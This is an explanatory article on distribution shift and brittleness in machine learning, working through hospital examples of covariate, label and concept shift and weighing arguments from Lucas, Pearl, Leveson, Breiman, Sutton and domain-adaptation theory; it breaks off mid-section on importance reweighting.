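# Distribution shift and brittleness of machine learning in dynamic, coupled systems

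## The claim and the terms it uses

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. The fitted program, called a model, makes predictions or decisions about new cases. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a change that a competent person or a good alternative method would handle.

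Some critics hold that machine learning models are most brittle, and perhaps incurably so, in systems that change over time and whose parts affect one another, such as the atmosphere, hospitals, markets and road traffic. They argue that a model fitted to isolated labelled examples learns patterns that last only while its surroundings stay the same. This position combines several claims, which are easier to separate once the terms have exact meanings.

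### Learning from labelled examples

Take a hospital that wants to predict which patients will deteriorate within two days. It collects the records of past patients. Each record has an input x (age, pulse, blood results) and a label y, which is the outcome. These records are the training set. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the simplest one counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Training searches a large family of candidate models f for one with a low average loss over the n records:

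R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, and choosing the model that minimises it is empirical risk minimisation. The hospital wants a low risk R(f), the expected loss over the whole population of patients, which nobody can compute without data on that whole population. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* presents empirical risk minimisation as a practical substitute for minimising R(f).

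A low training average proves little, since a model could store every record and look up the answers. Developers therefore hold some records back as a test set and score the finished model on those. The score is informative under the i.i.d. assumption, which is that all examples, including future cases, are drawn independently from one fixed distribution P(x, y). The test set is then a random sample of the cases the model will receive. *Generalization in Classification*, another textbook chapter, calculates how large the test set must be. It uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, under which the chance that the test error understates the true error by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is now the number of test examples. Setting t to 0.01 and the chance to 5% gives about 15,000 examples. The bound holds for any model, however opaque, provided the developers chose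 the model without using the test set.

Accuracy on held-out data is not a reliable guide to accuracy on future data that comes from a different distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company asked university students for samples to serve as the healthy group. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples from the same collection, but largely by detecting differences in age, diet and hormone levels rather than the disease.

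Data collected over time also tend to violate the other half of the assumption, independence. Ten thousand hourly readings from one patient carry much less information than one reading from each of ten thousand patients, so using n = 10,000 in Hoeffding's formula for the single patient would give an error bound that is far too tight.

### Three kinds of shift, in numbers

The joint distribution of an input x and an outcome y factors in two ways: P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, sorts shifts by the factor that changes. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. Concept shift over time is usually called concept drift.

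The effect of each on the error is easier to see if the hospital's only input is a blood marker that is either high or low. In the training data, 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. The marker is high in 80% of the patients who deteriorate and in 5% of those who do not. So 200 patients have a high marker, of whom 160 (80%) deteriorate, and 800 have a low marker, of whom 40 (5%) deteriorate. If all mistakes count equally, the rule with the lowest empirical risk is to raise an alarm whenever the marker is high. This rule gives 40 false alarms and 40 misses, an error of 8%. The table shows the same rule in three other hospitals.

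| Hospital (1,000 patients each) | High marker | Deteriorate | Errors of the alarm rule | Errors with no alarms at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Covariate shift | 500 | 425 | 125 | 425 |
| Label shift | 65 | 20 | 53 | 20 |
| Concept shift | 200 | 100 | 180 | 100 |

The hospital with covariate shift admits more patients with a high marker, but the risk at each marker level is unchanged. The error rises to 12.5% because these patients are harder to classify, and no other rule based on this marker would do better.

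Under label shift, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the marker behaves as before within each group. The error falls to 5.3%, but 49 of the 65 alarms are false, and a hospital with no alarm system would have made only 20 errors. A lower error rate can be misleading on real data too. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports accuracy changes in both directions across eight shifted tasks, and notes that accuracy can rise when the new data favour the majority class.

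In the hospital with concept shift, the marker is as common as ever, but a new treatment prevents most of the deteriorations among patients with the marker. Only 60 of those 200 patients deteriorate, down from 160. The rule's error rate reaches 18%, which is again worse than never predicting deterioration.

The shifts also differ in how easily staff can notice and repair them. Under label shift, the alarm sounds for 6.5% of patients, down from 20%. If staff assume the shift is a label shift, they can find the new share π of deteriorating patients by solving 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.065, which gives π = 0.02 without checking any outcomes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the general version of this calculation for many categories. But a drop to 6.5% fits covariate shift equally well, and in that case 80% of the alarms would still be genuine. Under concept shift, the alarm still sounds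 for 20% of patients, and staff can't detect the shift from the inputs. They need outcomes to tell which shift has occurred. If arbitrary changes are possible, so that every "cat" might become a "dog" while the pictures stay the same, no method can learn a classifier that withstands them.

The three types of shift are not fully separate. Label shift also changes P(y|x); in the example, the risk given an alarm drops from 80% to about 25%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) therefore reserves "concept shift" for cases in which both P(y|x) and P(x|y) change. A harder problem arises when the old and new inputs do not overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down in this case. If a hospital trained its model only on adults, its data contain no earlier relation between x and y for children, so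 there is nothing to compare the new relation with. The same problem arises with a heatwave more extreme than any on record.

### Systems that move and push back

The 1,000 patients in the example do not affect one another, and time plays no role. A dynamic system is one whose next state depends on its present state, written sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, uₜ), where u stands for outside influences. A coupled system is one whose parts influence one another, so that a change in one spreads to others. Both kinds of system can settle into regimes, which are ranges of conditions that each have a characteristic long-run behaviour. Free-flowing traffic and a standing jam are examples of regimes.

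In their control engineering textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) illustrate coupling with blood sugar. When glucose rises, the pancreas releases insulin and the liver stores the excess; when glucose falls, the pancreas releases glucagon, which has the opposite effect. Each organ affects the other, so reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular, and one has to analyse them together.

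Åström and Murray use "feedback" for any such circle. In discussions of machine learning, the term needs a narrower sense, the effect of a model's outputs on the data it later receives. Suppose the alarm prompted the new treatment in the hospital with concept shift. Then the model caused the shift, and 100 of its 140 "false" alarms concern patients whom the treatment saved. The error rate has more than doubled because the alarms lead to effective treatment. Other loops are less benign. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, but their credit has not improved. Feedback is not a defect in itself, since the governor on a steam engine uses it to hold the speed steady, but Åström and Murray warn that it can also produce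 oscillation or runaway behaviour.

An open-loop test scores a model on recorded data that its outputs cannot affect, while in a closed-loop test the model's outputs change the inputs it receives next. For example, a driving model may do well in an open-loop test at predicting a human driver's next move, where every prediction starts from a position the human had put the car in. In a closed-loop test, the model has to continue from the position its own last steering command put the car in.

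A rollout is a long prediction made by repeatedly feeding the model's output back in as its next input: ŝ₁ = f(s₀), then ŝ₂ = f(ŝ₁), and so on. A ten-day weather forecast with six-hour steps takes forty steps. The atmosphere does not react to forecasts, so a weather rollout involves no feedback in the narrow sense, but an early error can still affect every later step.

Kinds of shift can also be hard to tell apart in systems that change over time. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) considers a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic patterns change, the same count at the junction can lead to very different traffic over the next few minutes. Formally, this is concept shift, but some of it may come from what the input leaves out. If the input included the queues at neighbouring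 junctions, the old relation between input and later traffic might hold again, and the shift would then be covariate shift in a variable that nobody had recorded. This is probably the best reason to take complaints about missing context seriously.

### Brittle compared with what

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018), an engineering account, describes brittleness as a rapid fall-off or collapse once events push a system past its boundaries. This describes the shape of a performance curve, so it can be tested. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) found that the performance of the models it tested declined smoothly as the data moved away from the training distribution, at a rate sometimes comparable to that of humans. It also found the models far too unreliable for safety-critical use even before any shift, which is a serious fault but not brittleness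 in Woods's sense.

A drop in accuracy alone does not show whether a model is brittle or the task has become harder, as the hospital with covariate shift showed. A small drop does not show that a model is robust, either. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict where road users will go, and they point out that a weak predictor may degrade little because its accuracy was already low. In one test, they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, then removed those road users from the input, which should not affect the prediction. A naive predictor, with no access to the map or to other road users, missed the true end point by 11.4 metres on familiar scenes and 12.8 metres on the altered ones, a rise of 12%. The error of a learned model called Wayformer rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres, or 21%. Wayformer is more brittle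 by percentage lost, but it is still more than four times as accurate after the shift, so it would be the better choice.

Models can also be compared with people, but it is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a person. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) notes that humans have no finite, controlled training distribution, so it is unclear which pictures differ in distribution from those they learned on. The study therefore graded distorted photographs by how much trouble people had with them. In 11 of 65 conditions, people did not score significantly above chance, and it would be odd to call a model brittle for failing there. Sometimes, however, the comparison does reveal brittleness. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human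 champions won easily once the organisers had altered the track a little.

### The claim in four parts

With the terms fixed, the critics' charge comes apart into four claims.

1. A model's accuracy falls when conditions differ from those of its training data.
2. Accuracy falls further where errors accumulate or where the model's outputs feed back into its data.
3. The cause is training on isolated examples, without the context of the whole system.
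4. Data-driven methods cannot cure the problem, so these systems require mechanistic models, that is, models built from stated causes or physical laws and not fitted from data alone.

Someone can accept the early claims and reject the later ones, and each needs different evidence. Most methods, including human judgement, lose accuracy under shift, so the important question is how much a model loses compared with an alternative. Showing that accumulation or feedback makes things worse requires testing the same model inside and outside the loop. The claim about isolated examples is causal, but a model trained on them may fail for other reasons, such as too little data or an unforeseeable change in the world. A fair test would vary the context available in training and hold everything else fixed.

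The demand for mechanistic models is the boldest of the four. A single data-driven method that withstands a shift as well as a mechanistic model does would count against it, at least for that system. Mechanistic models also often contain constants fitted to past data. Critics differ on how far to take the demand. Birhane and Sumpter say in *The games we play* (2022) that complex adaptive systems need at least an expert-designed model for machine learning to tune, while *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) blames designs that leave all adaptation to human intervention.

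"Isolated labelled examples" is also an outdated description of much of the field. Language models learn by self-supervision, predicting the next word of a text, so the text itself provides the labels. The racing drone learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for good results. For Navarro and colleagues' predictors, one training example is an entire traffic scene, with a map and the track of every observed road user. Those predictors still lost accuracy under shift, so including such context evidently does not guarantee robustness. Training on sequences also usually means averaging a loss over many separate stretches of data, so the i.i.d. assumption tends to remain, applied to whole scenes instead of patients. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large models trained on broad data, applies the same three categories of shift to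 them.

The evidence on these four claims consists of conceptual arguments, theorems, simulations, benchmarks built from existing datasets, comparisons of forecasts with later outcomes, experiments with systems that act, and records of deployed models. A theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only for systems that meet its assumptions. Records of deployed models describe actual use but seldom isolate a cause.

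## Conceptual arguments against learning from data alone

In his 2008 article "The End of Theory", Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, argued that researchers with enough data can find patterns directly and no longer need causes or models of how a system works. This is the clearest version of the view that critics reject, and *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020) recounts the dispute that followed among scientists. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, also started in 2008. Hardly anyone defends Anderson's thesis in that form today, but the arguments against it establish quite different things, and some count equally against mechanistic models.

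### People who adapt to policy

The oldest of these arguments comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who criticised the models that governments used to compare policies in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). These models were systems of equations for consumption, investment and wages, with constants fitted to past data. Lucas argued that such equations describe people's decisions, and that people's best decisions depend on the taxes, prices and incomes they expect. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the decisions, so the fitted equations stop holding when the government needs them to evaluate the policy.

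Lucas's inflation example needs only one equation. Sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When prices rise faster than expected, they mistake part of the rise for extra demand and produce more. Suppose that output, in percent above its trend, equals 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation), and that everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to those years will find

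output above trend = 0.5 × inflation − 1

and the fit may be excellent. According to this line, 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend. But once the government openly runs 6% inflation, people expect 6%, and the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. The constant has moved from −1 to −3.

The slope can also change. In Lucas's model it is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If both variances equal 1, sellers attribute half of any price surprise to their own market. If erratic policy raises σ² to 3, they attribute only a quarter, and the same surprise produces half as much extra output.

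All of this is concept shift, and it can be large. Lucas reworked an earlier estimate of how much a tax credit raises investment, which was calculated as if the credit were permanent. If firms expect the credit to last about a year and then disappear for about five, they hurry to use it, and its effect is roughly 4.5 times the original estimate. If the credit returns often but never lasts, the effect is about 7 times the original estimate. Lucas expected more realistic delays to reduce these figures somewhat.

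Lucas accepted that the same models forecast the next few quarters well, because forecasters kept adjusting the constants. He also allowed that if a government follows a stable rule that people understand, economists can estimate from data how behaviour varies with the rule. In the inflation example, adding expected inflation as an input makes the relation stable again, so the apparent concept shift came from a missing variable. The same may be true of the traffic-signal controller that cannot detect neighbouring queues.

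Lucas's argument supports the first of the four claims, that accuracy falls when conditions change. It also supports the second, about feedback, where a government acts on a model's own forecasts. Theorists now study models that change what they predict. The argument gives little support to the demand for mechanistic models, because the models Lucas attacked already took the form of their equations from economic theory. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, also reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon found the alternative method of Lucas and Thomas Sargent open to the same objection. It would count against Lucas's argument if a fitted relation held steady through an announced change of policy when people had good reason to adapt. Keynesian economists tested for such changes in behaviour in the 1970s, and generally attributed that decade's combination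 of inflation and unemployment to other causes.

### What observation cannot settle

Lucas's problem arises because people have expectations, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a limit that applies even without people. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels: association, or what seeing x tells us about y, written P(y|x); intervention, or what y will be if somebody sets x, written P(y|do(x)); and counterfactuals, or what would have happened had x been different. Pearl holds that no amount of passively observed data can answer questions about intervention. For example, sales records show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but they do not show what doubling the price would do.

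Two imaginary hospitals show why. Both treat some patients with a drug, and both have these records:

| Drug | Illness | Patients | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mild | 450 | 405 |
| Yes | Severe | 50 | 5 |
| No | Mild | 50 | 45 |
| No | Severe | 450 | 45 |

In hospital A, the drug works. Doctors give it to a random half of the patients, and the illness turns mild in 90% of those treated and 10% of the rest. In hospital B, the drug does nothing, but doctors give it to 90% of the patients whose illness is already mild and 10% of those whose illness is severe. In both hospitals, 90% of mild cases and 10% of severe cases recover.

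If hospital A treats all 1,000 patients, 820 will recover, and if it treats none, 180 will. In hospital B, 500 will recover either way. A million records would only give more precise estimates of the same percentages. A model that predicts recovery from treatment alone would get the same held-out score in both hospitals. If both hospitals then treated everyone, the model's prediction of 82% recovery would still be right in hospital A, but only 50% would recover in hospital B.

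Knowing whether staff recorded severity before or after treatment would help. If they recorded it before, and nothing else influences both treatment and recovery, the analyst can average over severity z with a formula from Pearl: P(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|x,z)P(z). This correctly gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for hospital B. It also gives 0.5 for hospital A, which is wrong, and the analyst cannot determine from the table which case applies.

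Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the hospital example is not unusual. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to determine the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds that in one family of models with n variables, the missing information, measured in bits, grows in proportion to n² even with infinite observational data.

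Recent statements of the position are, if anything, stronger than Pearl's original. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that virtually all current language models are provably limited to the level of association. In January 2026, Pearl still thought that more data and computation would not overcome the limit, according to the summary of the *Making Sense with Sam Harris* episode *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026).

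The weak premise is that these models learn only from observation. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of reports of what happened when somebody changed something. A commenter on the forum post *At 87 Pearl is still able to change his mind* adds that people also write down their decisions, so a model can learn both knowledge and decision-making by imitation. The theorem does not describe a model trained on such text, or one that learns by trial and error.

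Whether models use this information well is a separate, empirical question. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reviews studies, mostly from 2023 and 2024, in which language models recalled known causal relations but did poorly at inferring new ones from statistics. In one study, seventeen models scored near chance. Further training produced high scores, but these collapsed when testers renamed the variables. This is clear brittleness, though in models that are now old. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), researchers trained language models on artificial worlds where the observed correlation had the opposite sign to the true effect. As they raised the share of experimental data from zero to 100% across six settings, accuracy on the sign of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Evidently, training on experimental data was not enough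 for the models to learn the sign reliably.

Pearl's argument supports the first claim wherever the change in conditions is an intervention. It supports only a weak form of the fourth, that causal information has to come from somewhere, whether experiments, text or assumptions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that correct causal assumptions without the correct observed frequencies also leave effects undetermined. A mechanistic model with the right causes but the wrong numbers therefore isn't guaranteed to predict effects correctly either. Pearl's point would matter less in practice if some method using passive records and no causal assumptions reliably predicted the results of new experiments in many different systems.

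### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, approached the matter from the other end. They assumed that an agent already copes with many shifts and worked out what it must have learned. Their answer is an approximate causal model of its environment. "Agent" here covers anything that makes decisions, including a classifier. The conditions matter:

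- The environment is a network of causes and effects that includes every common cause. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the agent need not observe all the variables.
- The agent's decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its score. This covers prediction and classification but not control, where actions change the state.
- At least some shifts change which decision is best.
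- The agent performs well under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment's variables. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, or remaps its values, without regard to the other variables.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so the result also covers agents that manage without being told.

Under these conditions, and in almost all environments, an outsider can reconstruct the causal network behind the score from the agent's decisions alone. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects only the spread of the outcome and never its average. If the agent falls short of the best possible score by a small amount δ, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough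 to find good decisions after a shift.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must bet on whether a patient in one of the two hospitals will recover. With probability p, somebody gives the patient the drug, and otherwise somebody prevents recovery. In hospital A the chance of recovery is 0.82p, so a good agent starts to bet on recovery once p exceeds about 0.61. In hospital B the chance is 0.5p, so the agent never has reason to bet on recovery. The switching point therefore reveals the drug's effect, even though the two hospitals have identical records.

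This theorem supports Pearl's view that robustness needs causal knowledge. But it holds however the agent was built, so it leaves open the possibility that a neural network could acquire such knowledge in training. Richens and Everitt mention a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers edited that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. Richens and Everitt also stress that if the training data do not determine the causal structure, no training method can recover it without further assumptions.

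The theorem establishes what success would involve but gives no reason to expect failure, so it does not support the demand for mechanistic models. Its fourth condition is also far stronger than a real user would ask for, and an agent that copes with only a few kinds of shift may need much less. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a follow-up, shows that in a dynamic system, an agent that optimises only its immediate reward need not learn how the environment moves from one state to the next. If a system coped with a wide range of real shifts and researchers could recover no causal structure from its decisions, the theorem would still be true, but its conditions would describe real tasks poorly.

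### Rare events, jumps and the cost of accuracy

Physicists who study complex systems worry instead that no amount of data reveals enough about some systems. In *Big Data*, Succi and Coveney (2018) argue directly against Anderson, starting from the law of large numbers. The error in the average of N independent measurements shrinks as 1/√N, provided the variance is finite, so four times as much data halves it. In turbulence or finance, however, one event changes the conditions for the next, and extremes are common. If human heights followed the Lorentz distribution, a bell curve with very thick tails, about 3% of people might be taller than 2.75 metres. For statistics dominated by such extremes, Succi and Coveney think the error is likely to shrink only as N^(−1/q), where q is larger when extremes count for more. With q = 8, halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

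This is a good reason to distrust predictions of rare events from a short record, and it also applies to a mechanistic model whose constants come from the same record. Their other arguments are weaker. They hold that nonlinear systems change abruptly while learning methods assume smooth relations, but decision trees, a standard method, predict in steps. They also argue that small errors in the data lead to a badly wrong fit, but a physical simulation of a chaotic system also diverges when it starts from slightly wrong measurements. Finally, they cite a proof by Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo that the number of accidental correlations grows faster than the number of real ones as a dataset grows. Testing on held-out data removes most accidental correlations, but it doesn't remove correlations that are real but misleading, like the one in hospital B.

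Succi and Coveney went too far in 2018 when they argued that a shortage of solved examples would leave "absolutely no chance" of applying machine learning to calculating the electronic structure of molecules. In 2021 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published a neural network that improved a standard approximation used in such calculations. Succi and Coveney also listed protein folding among the outstanding hard problems. Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, now count protein structure prediction among AI's genuine breakthroughs.

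Coveney and Highfield's current case is closer to the first claim: reliability collapses when inputs come from outside the training distribution. They cite a study of a model trained on the orbits of planets and other bodies. The model failed to apply Newton's mechanics when researchers adapted it to new physics tasks, even though the law of gravity follows from the accelerations in the trajectory data. This example fits the third claim poorly, since the model had trained on whole trajectories, not isolated examples. They want to combine physical theory with machine learning, which is a milder demand than replacing one with the other.

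A related argument concerns how slowly language models improve with scale. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, note that a language model's loss falls roughly as N^(−0.1), where N is the amount of data, parameters or computation. At that rate, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources. Critics replied that part of the loss is a floor that no amount of data removes, and that the rest falls much faster, with an exponent near 1/3, so halving that part would take about eight times the resources. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer that the floor dominates in large models, so the total still falls slowly. This is true but probably beside the point, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would be left with the floor.

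Their extension to rough data is more interesting. They estimate the exponent as 4h/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary and h measures smoothness. Smooth data have h = 1 and turbulent velocities about 1/3, so turbulence has the same exponent as smooth data with three times as many dimensions. If that holds, learning turbulent systems from data alone will take a great deal of data and computation. However, the exponents describe loss on data like the training data, so we can infer little from them about distribution shift. They also describe pretraining, and models trained further by reinforcement learning have since made very large gains in mathematics. The physicists' argument would be much weaker if a model fitted to an ordinary amount of data stayed accurate through a jump or an extreme unlike anything in that data.

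### Systems too open for one model

Birhane and Sumpter raise an objection that no amount of data would answer. They argue that a complex system has no natural boundary, that its history partly makes it what it is, and that its rules and meanings change. Any model simpler than the system leaves something out, and nobody can know in advance that the omission is harmless. They conclude that no single model can capture such a system, and recommend that experts use several models, even contradictory ones, and use machine learning to fit each one.

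In their football example, one simple model treats goals as random events whose rate depends on the strength of the two teams. It predicts results well enough to beat the betting strategies of bookmakers' customers, but it is useless to the players, who need to know which passes to attempt. Other models deal with the players' bodies or with referee bias.

Every model leaves things out, as Birhane and Sumpter acknowledge. That includes a mechanistic model of a city, so their argument supports using many models instead of one, but it does not favour mechanistic models over learned ones. An incomplete model can still be accurate, as the betting example shows. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They treated language as an open system beyond the reach of this approach and cited GPT-2's incoherent answers to common-sense questions. Current models routinely answer such questions coherently,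 whether or not they understand them.

The remaining argument is a warning that the meaning of a recorded variable can change in social systems. For example, what counts as "crime" in a police database depends on the law and on whom the police stop. This supports the first claim, and also the third to the extent that a training set's boundary is too narrow. A single learned model that stayed accurate in such a system through changes in law and custom would be strong evidence against both claims.

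### Safety as a property of the whole

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the systems engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its individual components. She reasoned that accidents can happen even when every component does what its designers specified, because of how the components interact. Testing components one by one therefore cannot establish that the system is safe.

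One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the craft deployed its legs during the descent, their sensors produced a brief false signal, which the engineers knew was normal. No part had failed, but the software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air.

In machine learning, measuring accuracy on held-out data is a component test. A hospital alarm can be accurate and still do harm if nurses learn to ignore it, or if it draws staff away from other patients. Leveson's argument supports the second claim, that problems grow when a model's outputs affect what happens next, and is a strong reason for closed-loop testing. But the lander's software contained no machine learning. Hand-written rules and physical models can interact just as badly, so the argument doesn't favor mechanistic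 components over learned ones. Evidence that component scores reliably predict accident rates across many different installations would weaken the argument.

### The case for prediction and scale

"Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), by the statistician Leo Breiman, is the best-known defence of learning from data alone, and it predates deep learning. Breiman complained that his colleagues assumed a simple mechanism behind their data, fitted its constants, and then treated conclusions about their model as conclusions about nature. If the mechanism was wrong, so were the conclusions. He preferred to treat the mechanism as unknown and judge any method by its accuracy on new data. On that test, methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, often beat the traditional models.

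This is a serious reply to the fourth claim, since a stated mechanism can be false and a mechanistic model can make wrong predictions with high confidence. But Breiman stated explicitly that the theory behind these methods assumes i.i.d. data, so the defence does not cover distribution shift. Breiman also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The choice among them hardly matters to someone who only wants predictions until the distribution shifts, when it can matter a great deal, as it does in hospital B.

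In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in human knowledge, which helped for a while until general methods that used more computation overtook it. He expects two methods, search and learning, to keep improving with computation. Sutton shares with Birhane and Sumpter the premise that the world's complexity is endless. They infer that no model can capture it, while he infers that people should stop trying to write it down and build systems that can discover it.

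Birhane and Sumpter reply that Sutton's successes come from tasks with clear boundaries, such as board games, and that nothing comparable has happened in social systems. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern and asks which problems it covers. That seems the right question, because the rules of chess do not change when a program becomes good at it, and a program can play millions of games against itself, which is impossible in a hospital. Sutton also concedes that modern vision networks have some structure built in. His evidence is about which approach wins on a fixed task after years of cheaper computation, so it weakens the fourth claim but not the first two. A shifting system in which hand-built mechanistic models kept their lead over learned ones, despite decades of growing computation and data, would fall outside Sutton's pattern.

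### Whether "reductionist" is the right word

Reductionism usually means explaining a whole through its parts, which describes mechanistic modelling better than machine learning, although critics often call machine learning reductionist. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells and handles clouds and radiation in separate routines. Lucas complained about a similar approach in economics, where theorists suggested separate equations for consumption, investment and wages, and the behaviour of the whole economy was whatever those equations produced together. End-to-end learning trains one model from raw input to final output without hand-designed stages, so its designers do not have to divide the system up in advance.

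The word is partly fair in another sense, because a training set reduces a system to the variables that somebody recorded, and a loss function reduces performance to one number. But if an important variable is missing, a mechanistic model that omits it will fail too, so the fault lies in the omission and not in learning itself. This version of the complaint is the same as the third claim. Missing context from neighbouring junctions would not explain a traffic controller's loss of performance after a change in traffic if an otherwise identical controller trained with data from those junctions lost as much.

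## Theorems on learning under changed data and feedback

Conceptual arguments can show that a model may fail, but not how badly. Learning theorists have proved limits on how much error a shift can add, beginning with shifts that the model does not cause.

### A limit on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. For every model f in the family that training searches,

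error of f on new data ≤ error of f on old data + ½d + λ

The term d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the two models disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the old error plus the new error of f*, the single model that does best on both distributions together.

On the new data, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds proves the formula.

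The theorem covers yes-or-no predictions and assumes that each dataset is an i.i.d. sample from its own distribution. Estimating d from samples also requires a model family of limited complexity. The theorem assumes nothing about how the two distributions are related, so it applies to every kind of shift. The hospital with one blood marker allows four rules: alarm for a high marker, for a low marker, for everybody or for nobody. Applied to the alarm rule for a high marker, the formula gives these limits:

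| Hospital | Old error | ½d | λ | Upper bound | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 8% | 30% | 20.5% | 58.5% | 12.5% |
| Label shift | 8% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 34.8% | 5.3% |
| Concept shift | 8% | 0% | 26% | 34% | 18% |

Staff can estimate d without outcomes from the new hospital, roughly by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and measuring its accuracy. Calculating λ requires those outcomes. Under concept shift, the terms staff can calculate without them add up to 8%, but the actual error is 18%.

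Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, where a model trained on one type of product had to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews of another. Error was greater when the distance between product types was greater, as expected from the formula. The formula's numerical values were useless, because for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. A related calculation may be more useful in practice. For a distance and model complexity close to those of the reviews, it is best under their theory to ignore the old data entirely, however plentiful, once about 3,130 labelled examples from the new distribution are available.

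*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that without labelled examples from the new distribution, no method can guarantee low error there unless both of the last two terms, d and λ, are small. This holds even if the method's users know that the shift is a covariate shift. If only one of the terms is small, then for any such method there are cases of covariate shift in which it has at least an even chance of being wrong on about half or more of the new data.

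Their simplest example uses evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the old data, all labelled 0, and the even-numbered points are the new data, all labelled 1. No input occurs in both sets, so the relation between input and outcome has not changed at any input. With fine enough spacing, d is also close to zero. Yet the cut-off rule that best fits the old data is wrong about nearly all the new data. The example is contrived, but two patients almost never have identical records either. An unchanged relation at every x therefore guarantees little unless similar patients also have similar risks.

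### Where reweighting works

A standard repair for covariate shift is to weight each old example by w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x) and minimise the weighted average loss. In the hospital with covariate shift, the share of patients with high markers rises from 20% to 50%, so these patients get the weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the others get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The alarm rule's 40 false alarms then count as 100 errors and its 40 misses as 25, for a total of 125 per 1,000 patients. This is exactly the new hospital's error rate, calculated without any outcomes from that hospital.

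It works because the old frequencies cancel:

Σ P_old(x) · w(x) · loss(x) = Σ P_new(x) · loss(x)

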